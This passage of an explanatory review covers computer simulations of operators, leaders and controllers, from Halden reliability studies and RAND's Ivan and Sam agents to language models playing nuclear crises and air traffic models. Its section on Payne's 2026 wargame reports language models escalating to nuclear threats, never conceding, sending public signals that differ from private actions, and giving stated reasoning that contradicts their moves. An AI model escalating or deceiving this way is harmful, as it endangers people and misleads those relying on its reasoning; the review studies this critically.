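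### Testing predictions at Halden

Most plants estimate human error without simulating anyone's thinking. An analyst studies the task, considers factors such as time pressure and display quality, and uses a published method to estimate the probability of an error. Different methods can give different answers, and for years researchers mainly compared the methods with one another, even though two methods that agree may both be wrong.

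In the International HRA Empirical Study (HRA is short for human reliability analysis), each team of analysts used its own method to predict how crews would perform particular tasks during accidents. Fourteen licensed crews then went through those accidents on the Halden simulator, and independent experts compared the results with the predictions. According to the NRC, the comparison covered nine actions in tube ruptures and four in accidents where the steam generators lost their water supply. Forester, Dang and colleagues (2014) set out the study's overall lessons in *The International HRA Empirical Study*.

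Such a test is a good way to check whether a method identifies the difficult tasks, but it cannot confirm small probabilities. If all 14 crews succeed at a task, the true failure rate could still be almost 20%, while a risk assessment may assume 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. Halden would need thousands of crews to check a rate of 1 in 1,000 directly.

The analysts' reasons therefore need to be right as well as their numbers, and *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study* stresses the importance of comparing both. An analyst might correctly predict that crews will be slow to find a burst tube but blame stress, when the real cause is a display that makes a difference in water level hard to see. A plant that relied on this explanation would train its operators to stay calm instead of fixing the display.

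### Advisers for the control room

While some researchers simulated operators, others wrote expert systems to advise them. *REACTOR* (Nelson, 1982) describes one under development at EG&G Idaho. Nelson compared a reactor crew to a doctor, who has little to do while the patient is healthy but must diagnose and treat an emergency quickly.

REACTOR was meant to use two strategies. The first was to identify the accident from its symptoms, much as MYCIN identified an infection. The second was to check whether the plant was still performing its essential functions, such as cooling the core, and to look for equipment that could restore any it had lost. The program stored the knowledge for this second strategy in "response trees".

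The second strategy is a sensible answer to brittleness because the core needs cooling whatever has gone wrong, and the program can suggest a working pump without identifying the fault. But the crew still needs a diagnosis. In the tube rupture, opening every available relief valve to cool the core could release radiation from the damaged generator.

Nelson's paper presents the evaluation of REACTOR as a future plan, so it has no evidence on whether the advice would have helped a crew. Other programs from the period were prototypes too. One had 70 rules and concentrated on one group of faults in one manufacturer's type of reactor. Researchers tried another on data from the Three Mile Island accident, a natural test but one whose answer was already known. A program that diagnoses a recorded accident correctly can still slow down operators who have to stop and read its messages. To find out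 whether such a program helps, researchers need to put crews through the same accidents with and without it.

### Language models take the operators' examination

Language models need much less knowledge engineering, since they have already learned some reactor physics from text. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) tested the reactor knowledge of one such model, Gemma 4 31B. They chose a model that anyone can download because power companies are often not allowed to send plant data to an outside service, and they ran it on a single workstation without a network connection.

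The test consisted of 14 past papers of the Generic Fundamentals Examination, which was part of the licensing process for US operators until the NRC discontinued it in 2022. Each paper had 50 multiple-choice questions on components, reactor theory and thermodynamics. Candidates needed at least 80% to pass, without rounding up. The researchers tested the model as released and after training it on 3,577 other questions with worked explanations. They also tried giving it relevant passages from government handbooks.

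| Version of Gemma 4 31B | Correct answers | Papers passed (out of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 51.9% | 0 |
| As released, with handbook passages | 62.3% | 0 |
| With extra training | 75.6% | 4 |
| With extra training and handbook passages | 79.8% | 8 |

The handbook rows show results for the method of splitting the handbooks that worked best after training. With another method, the untrained model reached 64.6% but still passed nothing.

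Eight passes out of 14 is about what one would expect from a candidate who can answer 79.8% of such questions. Its score will vary a little from paper to paper, and it will pass slightly more than half of them. The extra training clearly helped, but part of the gain may come from familiarity with the questions. The examiners took most questions directly from a published question bank and adapted some others from it. Hwang and colleagues removed exact matches from the training material, but similar questions remained.

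The result is a poor guide to what the strongest models of 2026 could do, because this one was small enough to run on a workstation. Even a perfect score would not show that a model could handle an emergency, for example by noticing that the water was rising in the wrong steam generator. The examination did not cover emergency procedures, and candidates for a licence also had to pass a separate examination about their own plant and an operating test.

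Tests that come closer to operating a plant have used much simpler and less demanding setups than the simulators on which Woods and Coyne compared their programs with crews. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), GPT-4o, now an old model, answered questions about live sensor readings from a laboratory test rig with no nuclear fuel. The system also used these readings to calculate figures such as total power and average heater temperature. *A Novel Task-Driven Method with Evolvable Interactive Agents Using Event Trees* (2025) had language models handle emergencies in a simplified plant simulation built with a video-game library.

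Researchers have also started to use language models to simulate operators. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) uses a separate copy of a model for each member of a control room team, so that a simulated operator can hold back a doubt or give in to a superior. It tries to reproduce the accidents at Three Mile Island and at Chernobyl in 1986. Its pass rates for face validity, meaning whether the behaviour looks realistic, were 43.5% and 52.6%.

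Those rates are low for a lenient test, and even the passes are hard to interpret, because the language model was probably trained on accounts of both events, the two most thoroughly documented team failures in the industry. The simulated operators might wait too long because the model can simulate hesitation, or because it learned what happened from those accounts. A fairer test would use new accidents on a simulator and keep the crews' results secret until the model had made its predictions.

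*NuHF Claw* (2026) proposes using language models to write the simulation of the operator rather than to play the operator. The model would generate code for ACT-R, a long-established program for simulating human memory and attention, and adapt it to what was happening in the plant. This is partly because a language model's output varies unpredictably, which makes it risky to let one make decisions in a control room. Separate code also lets researchers remove a single fact and see exactly how the decision changes, which is what made the third CES run informative.

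## Can a program simulate leaders in a crisis between nuclear powers?

Coyne could compare his simulated reactor crews with real ones, but no president has fought a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, so there are no real decisions to compare with a simulated president's. The US Defense Department nevertheless paid RAND, a research organisation, to write programs that simulated Soviet and American leaders in the 1980s.

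RAND began its programme out of dissatisfaction with war games in which teams of people play the two governments. Paul Davis, who directed the programme, complained in *Rand's Experience in Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Military-Political War Gaming* (1984) that such games were slow and expensive, and that one game shows little about what would have happened with a different person playing the president. RAND replaced each team with a program called an agent. The Red Agent made the Soviet decisions and the Blue Agent the American ones, while other programs handled third countries and calculated the results of battles. People could still take over any of these roles.

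The first Red Agent, which RAND demonstrated in January 1981, described a situation by 15 features, such as where the fighting was and how intense it had become. It then chose the action stored for the most similar situation on file, without using rules. RAND set subjective weights for how much each feature counted towards similarity. Deciding what should count is the difficulty the Dreyfus brothers raised about recognition. The program made plausible decisions quickly, but Davis called it essentially a black box. Its successors used rules that an analyst could read and dispute.

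### Ivan K and Sam 5

In *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games*, Davis, Bankes and Kahan (1986) wrote several alternative simulated leaders for each side, called "Ivans" for the Soviets and "Sams" for the Americans. They did not try to settle how a real Soviet leader would behave.

An analyst first wrote a short essay about the character. Ivan K looks down on the United States and takes risks to expand Soviet territory. He strongly wants to avoid nuclear war but would fight one he believed inevitable. Sam 5 would fire a few nuclear weapons to show resolve and restore deterrence, and would consider the strategy a failure if general nuclear fighting followed.

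The analyst then filled in a checklist of temperament, with entries such as willingness to take risks and commitment to allies. Some entries had a priority, in case they conflicted. Suppose a leader has promised to defend a region by any means but has also ruled out using nuclear weapons first, and an enemy is overrunning that region. The leader considers a nuclear plan if the promise has the higher priority, but only conventional plans if the ban does. In 1986, the checklist helped the people writing the rules, but the program did not yet use it directly.

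The finished program usually ran when something had gone wrong with the current war plan, for example because the opponent had escalated. It graded its status, prospects and risks from lower-level facts such as the position of the front line and the number of losses. It then updated its model of the opponent and ranked its options.

One table of rules covered a war in Europe in which someone had used a few nuclear weapons as a demonstration. If the Soviet side had met its goals, the simulated leader ended the war. If it was advancing, with good prospects and low risks, the first choice was to continue at the same level, and the second was general use of battlefield nuclear weapons. Before carrying out a plan, the program tested it in a "look-ahead", a simulation of the coming days based on the program's assumptions about how the opponent would behave. It moved to the second choice only if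 plans for the first failed this test.

### Eleven quiet days

The look-ahead therefore depended heavily on what the simulated leader believed about the other side. Davis and colleagues gave Ivan K six models of the United States. "Blue 1" is slow and indecisive, will not escalate further and might even surrender. "Blue 3" follows NATO's declared policy, up to and including an all-out nuclear strike on the Soviet Union. "Blue 6" is the worst case, an America willing to strike first at almost any level.

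During a conventional war in Europe, Ivan K chose between them like this:

| Warning that the West will escalate | Time since the war in Europe began | Present picture | New picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | More than 10 days | Any | Blue 1 |
| None | 10 days or less | Any | Unchanged |
| Nuclear use in Europe | Any | Blue 1 | Blue 3 |
| Nuclear use in Europe | Any | Blue 2 or higher | Unchanged |
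| Something worse | Any | Any | Blue 6 |

Suppose Ivan K starts with Blue 3, and eleven days pass without any sign that NATO is preparing to use nuclear weapons. The first row applies, so Ivan K switches to Blue 1 as its model of the opponent. When it tests a plan to escalate, the simulated Americans do not escalate in return, so the plan may pass.

If the last entry in that row were "Unchanged" instead of "Blue 1", Ivan K would still expect Blue 3 after the same eleven days. In the look-ahead, the same plan could then end with an all-out American strike, in which case the plan would fail and the program would try the next one. These outcomes come from reading the table, not from running the program, but they show why RAND wanted explicit rules. With such rules, two analysts who disagree about whether Ivan K would escalate can trace their disagreement to what he would conclude from eleven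 quiet days.

RAND could not ask the Soviet leadership how it would interpret NATO's restraint in a war that had not happened, whereas Woods and colleagues could have asked real operators whether they knew the fact missing from the third CES run.

### An expert system without experts

Davis and colleagues acknowledged that their field had "no real experts", because there had been very few crises between the superpowers and no wars. One reviewer called Ivan K "mealy-mouthed" and unlike any Soviet leader the West would meet in a crisis, while others found him very realistic. An infectious-disease specialist who objected to one of MYCIN's rules could cite patient cases, but these reviewers had only their general knowledge of the Soviet Union.

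The programs also covered a kind of conflict for which there was especially little evidence. Davis and colleagues limited them to very large crises and wars, most of them starting with a Soviet invasion of Iran. They excluded the types of crisis that had occurred since 1945, except the Cuban missile crisis. They also left out the short-term and personal political pressures that they said can dominate leaders' decisions in more ordinary crises.

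With no outcomes to predict, the team proposed other tests. The programs should usually do as well as experienced people running a war game, consider the factors that former policymakers thought important, reason in a way that people found fairly realistic, and help analysts think more clearly. In April 1986, before the programs had been used in an applied study, Davis and colleagues claimed that the prototypes had met all of these tests except the first, the only one that compares their performance with people's. They admitted that this judgement was subjective. It rested partly on watching human players discuss escalation, and those discussions were less sophisticated than is often assumed. This makes the programs' success less impressive, because imitating a simple discussion is easier than making a good decision.

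Davis moved closer to cognitive simulation in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (1989). He wanted to model how a leader might come to order a nuclear first strike, including through bad reasoning. He first wrote short stories that led to such a decision, then compared them with psychological research on human error and arranged the lines of reasoning in a tree.

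Most of the paths involved desperation and fatalism rather than calculation. A leader might conclude that total war was inevitable and imminent, or that the enemy was almost certain to strike first. Ordinary habits of thought could make such ideas more convincing. People ignore unlikely events, exaggerate the merits of the option they already prefer, and see an opponent as purely malevolent. Davis said nobody could validate such a model empirically. He thought it was valuable mainly because it laid out the reasoning for others to inspect.

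### Language models as national leaders

A language model can play a leader without anyone first writing a leader model like Ivan K. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites two studies from 2024 that tested language models of the time in military scenarios. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts who faced the same kind of crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was framed, and they could not represent meaningful differences between opponents.

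Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, wanted longer games in which a player could build a reputation and lose it. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have successors. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Payne compared the models only with each other, and no humans played.

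The models led two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident was told.

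The models could choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw only descriptions in words, but Payne scored each action on a scale of escalation, where 0 meant returning to the starting position and 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war. The table shows how often each model reached four thresholds. Payne reports percentages, which match counts out of 14 if both sides of each model's game against a copy of itself are included.

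| Threshold | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts, posturing or demonstrations (125 or more) | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons (450 or more) | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes (850 or more) | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The second row may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. A model that jumped straight to a strategic threat scored 850, so it seems to count as having crossed the 450 threshold even if it had not fired anything. Still, these are high rates for weapons that no country has used in war since 1945.

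The last row needs even more care because it combines deliberate and accidental all-out wars. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, but both of GPT-5.2's came from the accident rule. In one of those games, GPT-5.2 signalled and then chose an expanded nuclear campaign, scored at 725, which it described as limited to military targets. The simulation then raised its action to 1,000, the score for all-out war. Payne writes in a footnote that the model chose all-out war while calling it limited, but the paper's main text makes clear that it chose the expanded campaign.

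Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The models chose none of them in roughly 650 decisions. Models that were losing sometimes reduced the violence, but the most accommodating thing they did was return to the starting position, which happened 45 times. A simulation whose leaders never concede would be unlikely to reach a settlement like the one that ended the Cuban missile crisis, in which Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

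### What a deadline changed

GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with a deadline. The median of its highest score per game rose from 175 to 900. If the games were independent, a difference this large in how often it crossed the threshold would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand.

The deadline itself may not be the cause. Payne did not run the same scenario with and without one, so the games with deadlines also had different stories, and he acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects. He could do so by adding a deadline to an open-ended scenario and changing nothing else. Either explanation is a problem for anyone thinking of using such a model, because an official has to write the description of the crisis, often in a hurry, and two officials will not write the same one.

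The other models also failed to predict the change. In one game with a limit of 12 turns, Claude was far ahead on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had not acted on a nuclear threat, and Claude assessed that "their resolve may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still predicted only another threat.

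Claude's mistake was much like the rule in the first row of Ivan K's table, where restraint counts as a sign of weakness. RAND's analysts could find that row and change it. Payne had about 780,000 words of the models' written reasoning, far more than Ivan K could produce. But the reasons a language model gives are not a reliable record of how it reached a decision. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, and on the same turn it escalated to a strategic nuclear threat.

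### What would "better than an expert" mean?

Decisions in a nuclear crisis have no reference standard. Even a peaceful ending does not prove that the leaders chose well.

Suppose, for illustration, that one way of handling a crisis carries a 10% risk of nuclear war and another carries 30%. Either way, the crisis will probably end without nuclear war, and the leader who took three times the risk may be praised for firmness. A researcher would need about 60 similar crises handled each way to tell the two policies apart with reasonable confidence, but only a handful of crises have occurred, and they all differed from one another.

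Human players' choices in a war game don't reliably show how leaders would act in a real crisis, because the players know that no city will be destroyed. This could make them more reckless than real leaders, or more cautious if they worry about how colleagues will judge them. Lamparth and colleagues found that language models played more aggressively than experts. This is a good reason for concern about the models, but it doesn't show whether the models or the experts would handle a real crisis better.

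Winning is also a poor standard. Claude had the best record in Payne's tournament, winning eight of 12 games against the other models, and it threatened strategic nuclear strikes in most of its games. Every game had a winner, and most ended in a knockout. A real government might prefer a draw to a victory that carried a serious risk of nuclear war, but a win rate doesn't account for that preference.

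Even measures that sound objective depend on the game's design. Payne reports that Claude's predictions in open-ended games missed the opponent's action by 85 points on average, on a scale he devised himself. The size of an error on that scale doesn't always reflect how serious it is. Mistaking the last warning for the start of all-out war is an error of only 50 points, though it matters much more than mistaking one diplomatic protest for another.

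### Exploring possibilities and giving advice

The lack of a reference standard matters less if the aim is to find out what could go wrong. An analyst can run the same war against a cautious Ivan and a reckless one, and look for a policy that avoids disaster with both, without knowing which is more realistic. *New Paradigms and New Challenges*, a later work by Davis, recommends this kind of search for strategies that hold up despite uncertainty. Human games are too slow for it, and RAND had trouble even finding enough specialists to play the Soviet side.

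Writing the rules can be useful in itself. Davis (1989), assessing his own work in *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents*, reported that the rigour of modelling could change people's basic views about escalation, and thought the approach had revolutionary potential. The benefit may not require a working program. In *Synthetic Cognitive Modeling of Adversaries for Effects-Based Planning*, Davis (2002) described qualitative models of adversaries' reasoning that were not automated, and he intended them for high-level decision meetings.

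Exploring a crisis takes less work with language models, which can also produce moves that no rule-writer thought of. Their weakness is that nobody chose the assumptions behind those moves. The three models made no concessions in twenty-one games, but this is better evidence about the models than about how governments behave. Payne thinks such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. Researchers could start by having people play his scenarios under the same rules. This would show whether the models play as people do, but not whether either would act that way in office.

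Using a program for advice is different, because a leader needs to know how often it is wrong. People can count the mistakes of a program that recommends antibiotics, but not those of one that recommends whether to escalate, and the existing evidence is discouraging. The models missed sudden changes in an opponent's behaviour when these mattered most, and a different description of the crisis might have produced different advice. RAND's rules had a narrower version of the problem, because they did not deal well with a war in which both superpowers sent forces to support rival sides in the Middle East, which was a plausible way for a war to begin.

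Davis thought a program might help leaders in a real crisis without recommending an action. In his study of first strikes, he suggested that analysts could anticipate many of the dangerous ideas and prepare information to counter them. If an adviser said that the enemy was certain to attack, for example, the program could display a list of other explanations for the enemy's apparent actions, including a false alarm like the Soviet one of 1983. People would write and review that list in peacetime, and a leader could judge each explanation without having to trust the program's overall conclusion.

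A program that recommends escalation requires more trust than this, even if it controls no weapons. Commitments to keep nuclear weapons under human control do not rule out such a program, since the person who gives the order may be following its advice.

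## How has an air traffic controller's reasoning been modelled?

A simulated air traffic controller is easier to test than a simulated president, because control centres train their staff on standard traffic problems that a program can also attempt.

An en route controller manages aircraft flying between airports within a block of airspace called a sector. *Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Air Traffic Control Automation* (Spencer, 1989) describes four parts of the job. The controller hands each aircraft over to the next sector, whose controller must accept it before it leaves. Pilots normally navigate for themselves, but the controller can take an aircraft off its route by giving it a compass heading, and must then steer it until it is back on a route. Pilots need the controller's clearance to change altitude, but they decide how fast to climb or descend. Above all, the controller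 keeps aircraft apart. In Spencer's training problems, aircraft had to be 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or, failing that, 1,000 feet apart vertically. The vertical minimum rose to 2,000 feet at altitudes above about 29,000 feet, where altimeters of the time were less accurate.

### One conflict, calculated and by eye

Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude on tracks that cross at right angles. Both fly at 480 knots, which is 8 nautical miles a minute. Aircraft A is 40 miles from the crossing and aircraft B is 44 miles from it. After t minutes, Pythagoras' theorem gives the distance between them:

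distance² = (40 − 8t)² + (44 − 8t)²

The distance is smallest after 5.25 minutes, when A is 2 miles past the crossing and B is 2 miles short of it:

√(2² + 2²) = 2.8 miles

They are less than 5 miles apart for about 44 seconds.

B reaches the crossing 4 miles behind A. For two aircraft at equal speeds on tracks like these, the closest distance is this gap divided by √2, so keeping them at least 5 miles apart requires a gap of at least 7.1 miles. B has to drop back another 3.1 miles, a delay of about 23 seconds.

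A full circle would delay B far too much, because it takes at least two minutes, according to Spencer. Slowing B by about 35 knots immediately would be enough, but aircraft can't change speed much, so controllers generally prefer a turn or a change of altitude. They also need a margin, because if B lost exactly 23 seconds and then flew 5 knots faster than expected, the two aircraft would pass about 4.7 miles apart.

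The geometry of a solution is easier to work out than its other constraints. A turn may send B towards a third aircraft, into a storm or close to the next sector, whose controller must then agree to the turn. B may be too near its maximum altitude to climb. If B is about to land, keeping it high may leave too little distance to descend. Spencer thought that hundreds of such considerations could affect whether a solution was acceptable.

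Controllers use shortcuts instead of solving equations for every pair of aircraft. Fifteen aircraft make 105 pairs, but a controller can group them by altitude. If they are spread evenly over five levels, only 15 pairs share a level. The controller can also check known trouble spots first, such as a point where two busy airways cross, and reuse a standard remedy. With A and B, the controller only needs to notice that both are at the same level and about the same distance from the same crossing, and then turn the later one slightly so that it passes behind. Klein's fire commanders worked in much the same way, recognising a kind of fire and thinking of an action along with it.

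Grouping by altitude has a cost, since it can hide a conflict with an aircraft that is about to descend through someone else's level.

The French ERATO project modelled controllers to show them only the aircraft relevant to a problem. Such a filter needs a good model, because a controller may overlook an aircraft that the filter leaves out.

### Programs that ran a whole sector

According to Spencer, R. B. Wesson was the first to apply artificial intelligence to air traffic control. Wesson (1977), in *Planning in the World of the Air Traffic Controller*, presented a planner for the controller's complete job. He tested it on problems from American training centres, each of which simulates about an hour of traffic in a real sector. The program handled the basic aspects of several of these problems.

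Some later programs attempted less. Shively's *AIRPAC* describes an expert system that used rules gathered from controllers to suggest a single "best" manoeuvre for each conflict. It worked on static situations, in which the aircraft never moved and no others arrived. Spencer compared such tests to chess problems, which have only an artificial relation to a game of chess. A turn that solves one conflict may cause another three minutes later, which a static test cannot show.

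Spencer's own program, written at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, again covered the controller's whole job. It made a plan for every aircraft in the sector and predicted where each would be. Modules called plan critics each looked for one kind of fault and scored the plan, with higher scores for worse faults. The program weighted the scores and added them up, then used changes the critics suggested to search for a plan with a lower total.

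The version Spencer tested recognised only three kinds of fault: a conflict, an arriving aircraft that would not descend in time, and a passing aircraft held too far from the altitude its pilot had requested. If we invent some weights for illustration, a plan containing a conflict might score 100, one that brought an arrival in too high 40, and one that kept a passing aircraft a little low 10. The program would choose the third plan because it has the lowest score. Most of the program's knowledge of air traffic control was in the critics and their weights, which Spencer set by trial and adjustment.

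In one example, an aircraft bound for Boston was due to start its descent just before Albany, where another aircraft would cross its path. The pilot would choose the rate of descent, so the program represented the aircraft's future altitude as a range between the slowest and fastest likely descents. It found the conflict at Albany and began to resolve it. It would detect only afterwards that the descent also conflicted with a third aircraft, flying from New York to Montreal. Spencer acknowledged that a better program would find all the conflicts first and might resolve several with one action.

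The program handled the two simplest of the Boston centre's 18 training problems, but kept up in real time with only the easier one. It examined changes to the current plan but not further changes to those changes, so it would probably reject a good manoeuvre that needed a small correction to a third aircraft. It resolved most conflicts by altitude. Where two routes merged, it could order an aircraft to fly a full right-hand circle without checking that the airspace was free. Spencer had aimed for a novice's proficiency, and these results support no more than that.

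They also do not show that the program reasoned like a novice. Spencer took his method from chess programs, which search forwards from the current position because a game has too many acceptable endings to work backwards from one. He wanted controllers to find the program's plans intuitive, just as members of a control team understand one another's actions without long explanations. But he did not study how the program would communicate with controllers, so whether they would have understood its plans remained untested.

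### Predicting a controller's slips

In *Simulating Human Performance in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, Freed (1998) aimed to simulate a controller who makes mistakes. His program, APEX, was meant to help designers find faults in a screen or procedure before building it.

Freed's everyday example is the cash machine. On older machines, people often took their money and left their bank card behind. Once they had the money, which was their main goal, they walked away from the only thing that could remind them of the card. Newer machines return the card first. Almost everyone recognises this kind of slip from experience, yet the designers of the older machines failed to prevent it. Freed's explanation was that people can easily use abstract knowledge about error to explain a slip, but find it hard to use that knowledge to foresee one.

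One existing remedy was to imagine a user's actions one at a time and go through a checklist at each step, which was feasible for a task like forwarding a telephone call. But Freed expected a task as complex as air traffic control to involve tens of thousands or even millions of events to check, so he gave the work to a computer.

APEX simulates a person's gaze, hands, voice and memory as limited resources that tasks compete for. Its simulated controller follows "sketchy plans", outlines whose details it fills in as the situation develops. If two tasks both need the eyes, such as checking a crossing on the radar and reading another aircraft's details, the program must give one priority and may interrupt the other. APEX also uses a theory of error to make the simulated controller make mistakes in certain circumstances.

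A controller can make an error much like the one at the cash machine. A controller who turns an aircraft to avoid a conflict has achieved the main goal once the two aircraft have passed, but still has to put the turned aircraft back on its route. If the screen doesn't show that it is off its route, and other traffic demands attention, the controller may forget. Marking the aircraft on the screen would help more than printing a warning in the manual.

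Freed applied APEX to three example incidents, involving a wrong runway, a wrong heading and wrong equipment. Examples that the builder selects can show how a design might lead to a slip, but not how often controllers would make it. Freed himself was modest about this. He argued that even a crude and largely untested theory of error could be useful if it predicted error rates to within a factor of ten or helped designers identify the riskiest circumstances.

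### The Air Force compares four models with people

The US Air Force Research Laboratory organised a more systematic test, the Agent-based Modeling and Behavior Representation (AMBR) project. *The AMBR Model Comparison Project* (Gluck and Young, 2001) explains that several teams modelled the same task, each with a different cognitive architecture. A cognitive architecture is a general program with built-in assumptions about how people remember, perceive and act, to which the modeller adds knowledge of a task. The four architectures in the first round were ACT-R, COGNET/iGEN, D-COG and EPIC-Soar. BBN Technologies acted as moderator, and people performed the task for comparison.

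The task was a much simplified form of en route control. Aircraft flew only north, south, east or west. By clicking on a screen, the player had to accept incoming aircraft, welcome them, pass outgoing ones to the next controller and answer requests to fly faster. If the player dealt with an aircraft too late, it turned red and went into a holding pattern, which added 50 penalty points plus 10 a minute. Failing to welcome an aircraft added only one point a minute.

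Players did not have to keep the aircraft apart. The most similar task was refusing a request for more speed if another aircraft was directly ahead. The contest therefore tested how people handle many small tasks at once, an important part of a controller's work, but it had little bearing on how controllers find or resolve conflicts.

One version of the screen made players read lists of messages to find out what needed doing, while the other showed it by the aircraft's colour.

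*Modeling with Perceptual and Memory Constraints* (Rosbe, Chong and Kieras, 2001) describes EPIC-Soar, a model with a memory that faded and a simulated eye that saw fine detail only near the point it was looking at. If an aircraft's position had faded from memory, the model searched the screen. In a long search it might look at the same aircraft twice because the first look had also faded. When several messages arrived, it dealt with outgoing aircraft first, since those were most likely to end up in a holding pattern. The coloured screen gave the model far less to read and remember, which plausibly explains why colour helps people.

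The model's scores only partly matched people's. The model ran so slowly that Rosbe and colleagues could run only one trial per condition. Individual runs tended to fall within the range of human scores, but this is a weak test when people differ a lot from one another, and the averages and the spread did not match. Without the colours, the model's best score was much worse than the best person's, and the team suspected that the model forgot too much. Gluck and Young summarise the round more favourably, reporting that all four models approximated the trends and typical values in the human data. The two accounts need not conflict, because Rosbe and colleagues were using the practice scenarios supplied for adjusting the models.

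The models also had to report how hard they were working. Rosbe and colleagues gave each pending task a cost, from 1 for welcoming an aircraft to 10 for one that had turned red, and used this formula:

workload = scaling factor × total cost ÷ time

The team admitted making up the workload value of each task. The formula correctly gave a higher workload for the screen without colours, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because on that screen the model added a task's value again whenever it simulated forgetting and then remembering the task. In some cases, workload and penalty points moved in opposite directions. The team could not tell whether this was a bug or a realistic feature, since people's own ratings of workload are also a poor guide to how well they perform. Lebiere's *A Theory-Based Model of Cognitive Workload and Its Applications* presents a workload model based on ACT-R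 and validated on a synthetic air traffic control task. Its predictions also vary with how much help the screen gives.

### Learning a rule while the traffic continues

AMBR's second round was spent mainly on converting the software to a common standard. The project then added a learning problem, which Gluck and Pew describe in a later summary also called *The AMBR Model Comparison Project*. Pilots now asked to change altitude, and players had to learn from experience which requests to accept. The answer depended on the aircraft's size, its remaining fuel and the turbulence, each of which had two possible values, giving eight combinations.

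| What decided the correct answer | What a player had to learn |
|---|---|
| One property | A single rule, such as "accept if turbulence is low" |
| One property, with exceptions | The rule and the cases that break it |
| No rule | The answer for each combination |

Each player got one of these three versions and had 0, 12 or 16 aircraft to hand over to other controllers. This made nine conditions, with ten people in each. After an hour's training, the players went through eight ten-minute scenarios, each with 16 altitude requests.

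The modellers received the human learning results while still building their programs, so Gluck and Pew expected the models to fit them fairly well. A good fit would therefore not be strong evidence that people learn the way the models do.

The organisers withheld the human results of a transfer test, which checks how people apply what they have learned to new cases. This made it a better test of the models than the learning results, as with Coyne's first predictions about reactor crews. Gluck and Pew's summary mentions the test but does not give its outcome, and the fit to the learning results alone cannot show whether the models could predict people's behaviour or only reproduce it.

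Callantine (2006) compared simulated controllers with human ones on a task closer to real control, in the busy airspace around an airport. He tried four control strategies, and the programs resembled people more closely when there were fewer clearances to choose from and the aircraft's resulting behaviour was more constrained. Even a poor model would be expected to do better under those conditions, because two controllers with only one sensible option will agree whatever their reasoning. Situations with several acceptable answers are more informative about how controllers think, and the match was worse there.

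### Pilots who turned towards the gate

A simulation of pilots gives better evidence that skilled people resort to fast heuristics when they are short of time. Byrne and Kirlik (2005), in *Using Computational Cognitive Modeling to Diagnose Possible Sources of Aviation Error*, studied pilots taxiing from the runway to the gate at Chicago O'Hare. NASA had put 18 airline crews through 54 flight-simulator trials in poor visibility. A controller gave each crew a list of turns. On 12 occasions, a crew strayed at least 50 feet from the centre line of the route and either didn't notice immediately or noticed only when a controller corrected it.

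From task analyses and interviews with two airline pilots, Byrne and Kirlik identified five ways of choosing a turn:

| Strategy | Speed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Remember the controller's instruction | Fast | Declines as time passes |
| Turn towards the gate | About 2.5 seconds | About 81% |
| Reduce whichever distance to the gate is larger, forwards or sideways | Fairly fast | Good at all nine airports studied |
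| Work it out from the map | Slowest | High only for crews who know the airport well |
| Guess | Very fast | Depends on the number of possible turns |

To measure how well the two gate heuristics worked, they had a pilot draw the 284 routes he would expect at nine major airports. They then built a simulated captain in ACT-R. As the aircraft approached a junction, the program estimated how long the captain had to decide, based on the distance and the braking needed for the sharpest turn. It usually picked the most accurate strategy he could finish in time, with some random variation. When he had between about 2.5 and 8 seconds, it picked the gate heuristics most often.

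This is a sensible way to use a few seconds, but it should fail where the correct route leads away from the gate. The crews' mistakes followed that pattern. They crossed junctions 582 times, and the instructions sent them away from the gate in only 48 of these crossings. Yet 7 of the 12 errors occurred at junctions where the instructions contradicted both gate heuristics, and crews made at least one error at every such junction. Crews therefore went wrong in at least 7 of the 48 crossings that led away from the gate (about 15%) and in at most 5 of the other 534 (less than 1%).

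NASA had given Byrne and Kirlik descriptions of the errors beforehand, so the simulation was not a blind prediction. Four of the 12 errors came from crews losing track of where they were, which the model did not cover. NASA attributed another four to execution, and in three of those the crew had found the painted lines confusing. Byrne and Kirlik note that these crews, too, turned towards the gate or the concourse. But their simulated captain always carries out a turn correctly once he has chosen it, so the model cannot explain why a crew would choose correctly and then follow the wrong line.

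The difference between 15% and less than 1% is still hard to dismiss, and it is useful because a controller or a program can identify in advance the junctions where an instruction contradicts the obvious turn. The errors also almost disappeared when NASA gave crews a moving map and signs projected into their view.

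## How do automated control tools compare with working controllers?

Spencer and Freed worked with training problems and example incidents. In the 1980s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control, planned to have a computer do much of the en route controller's job on real flights.

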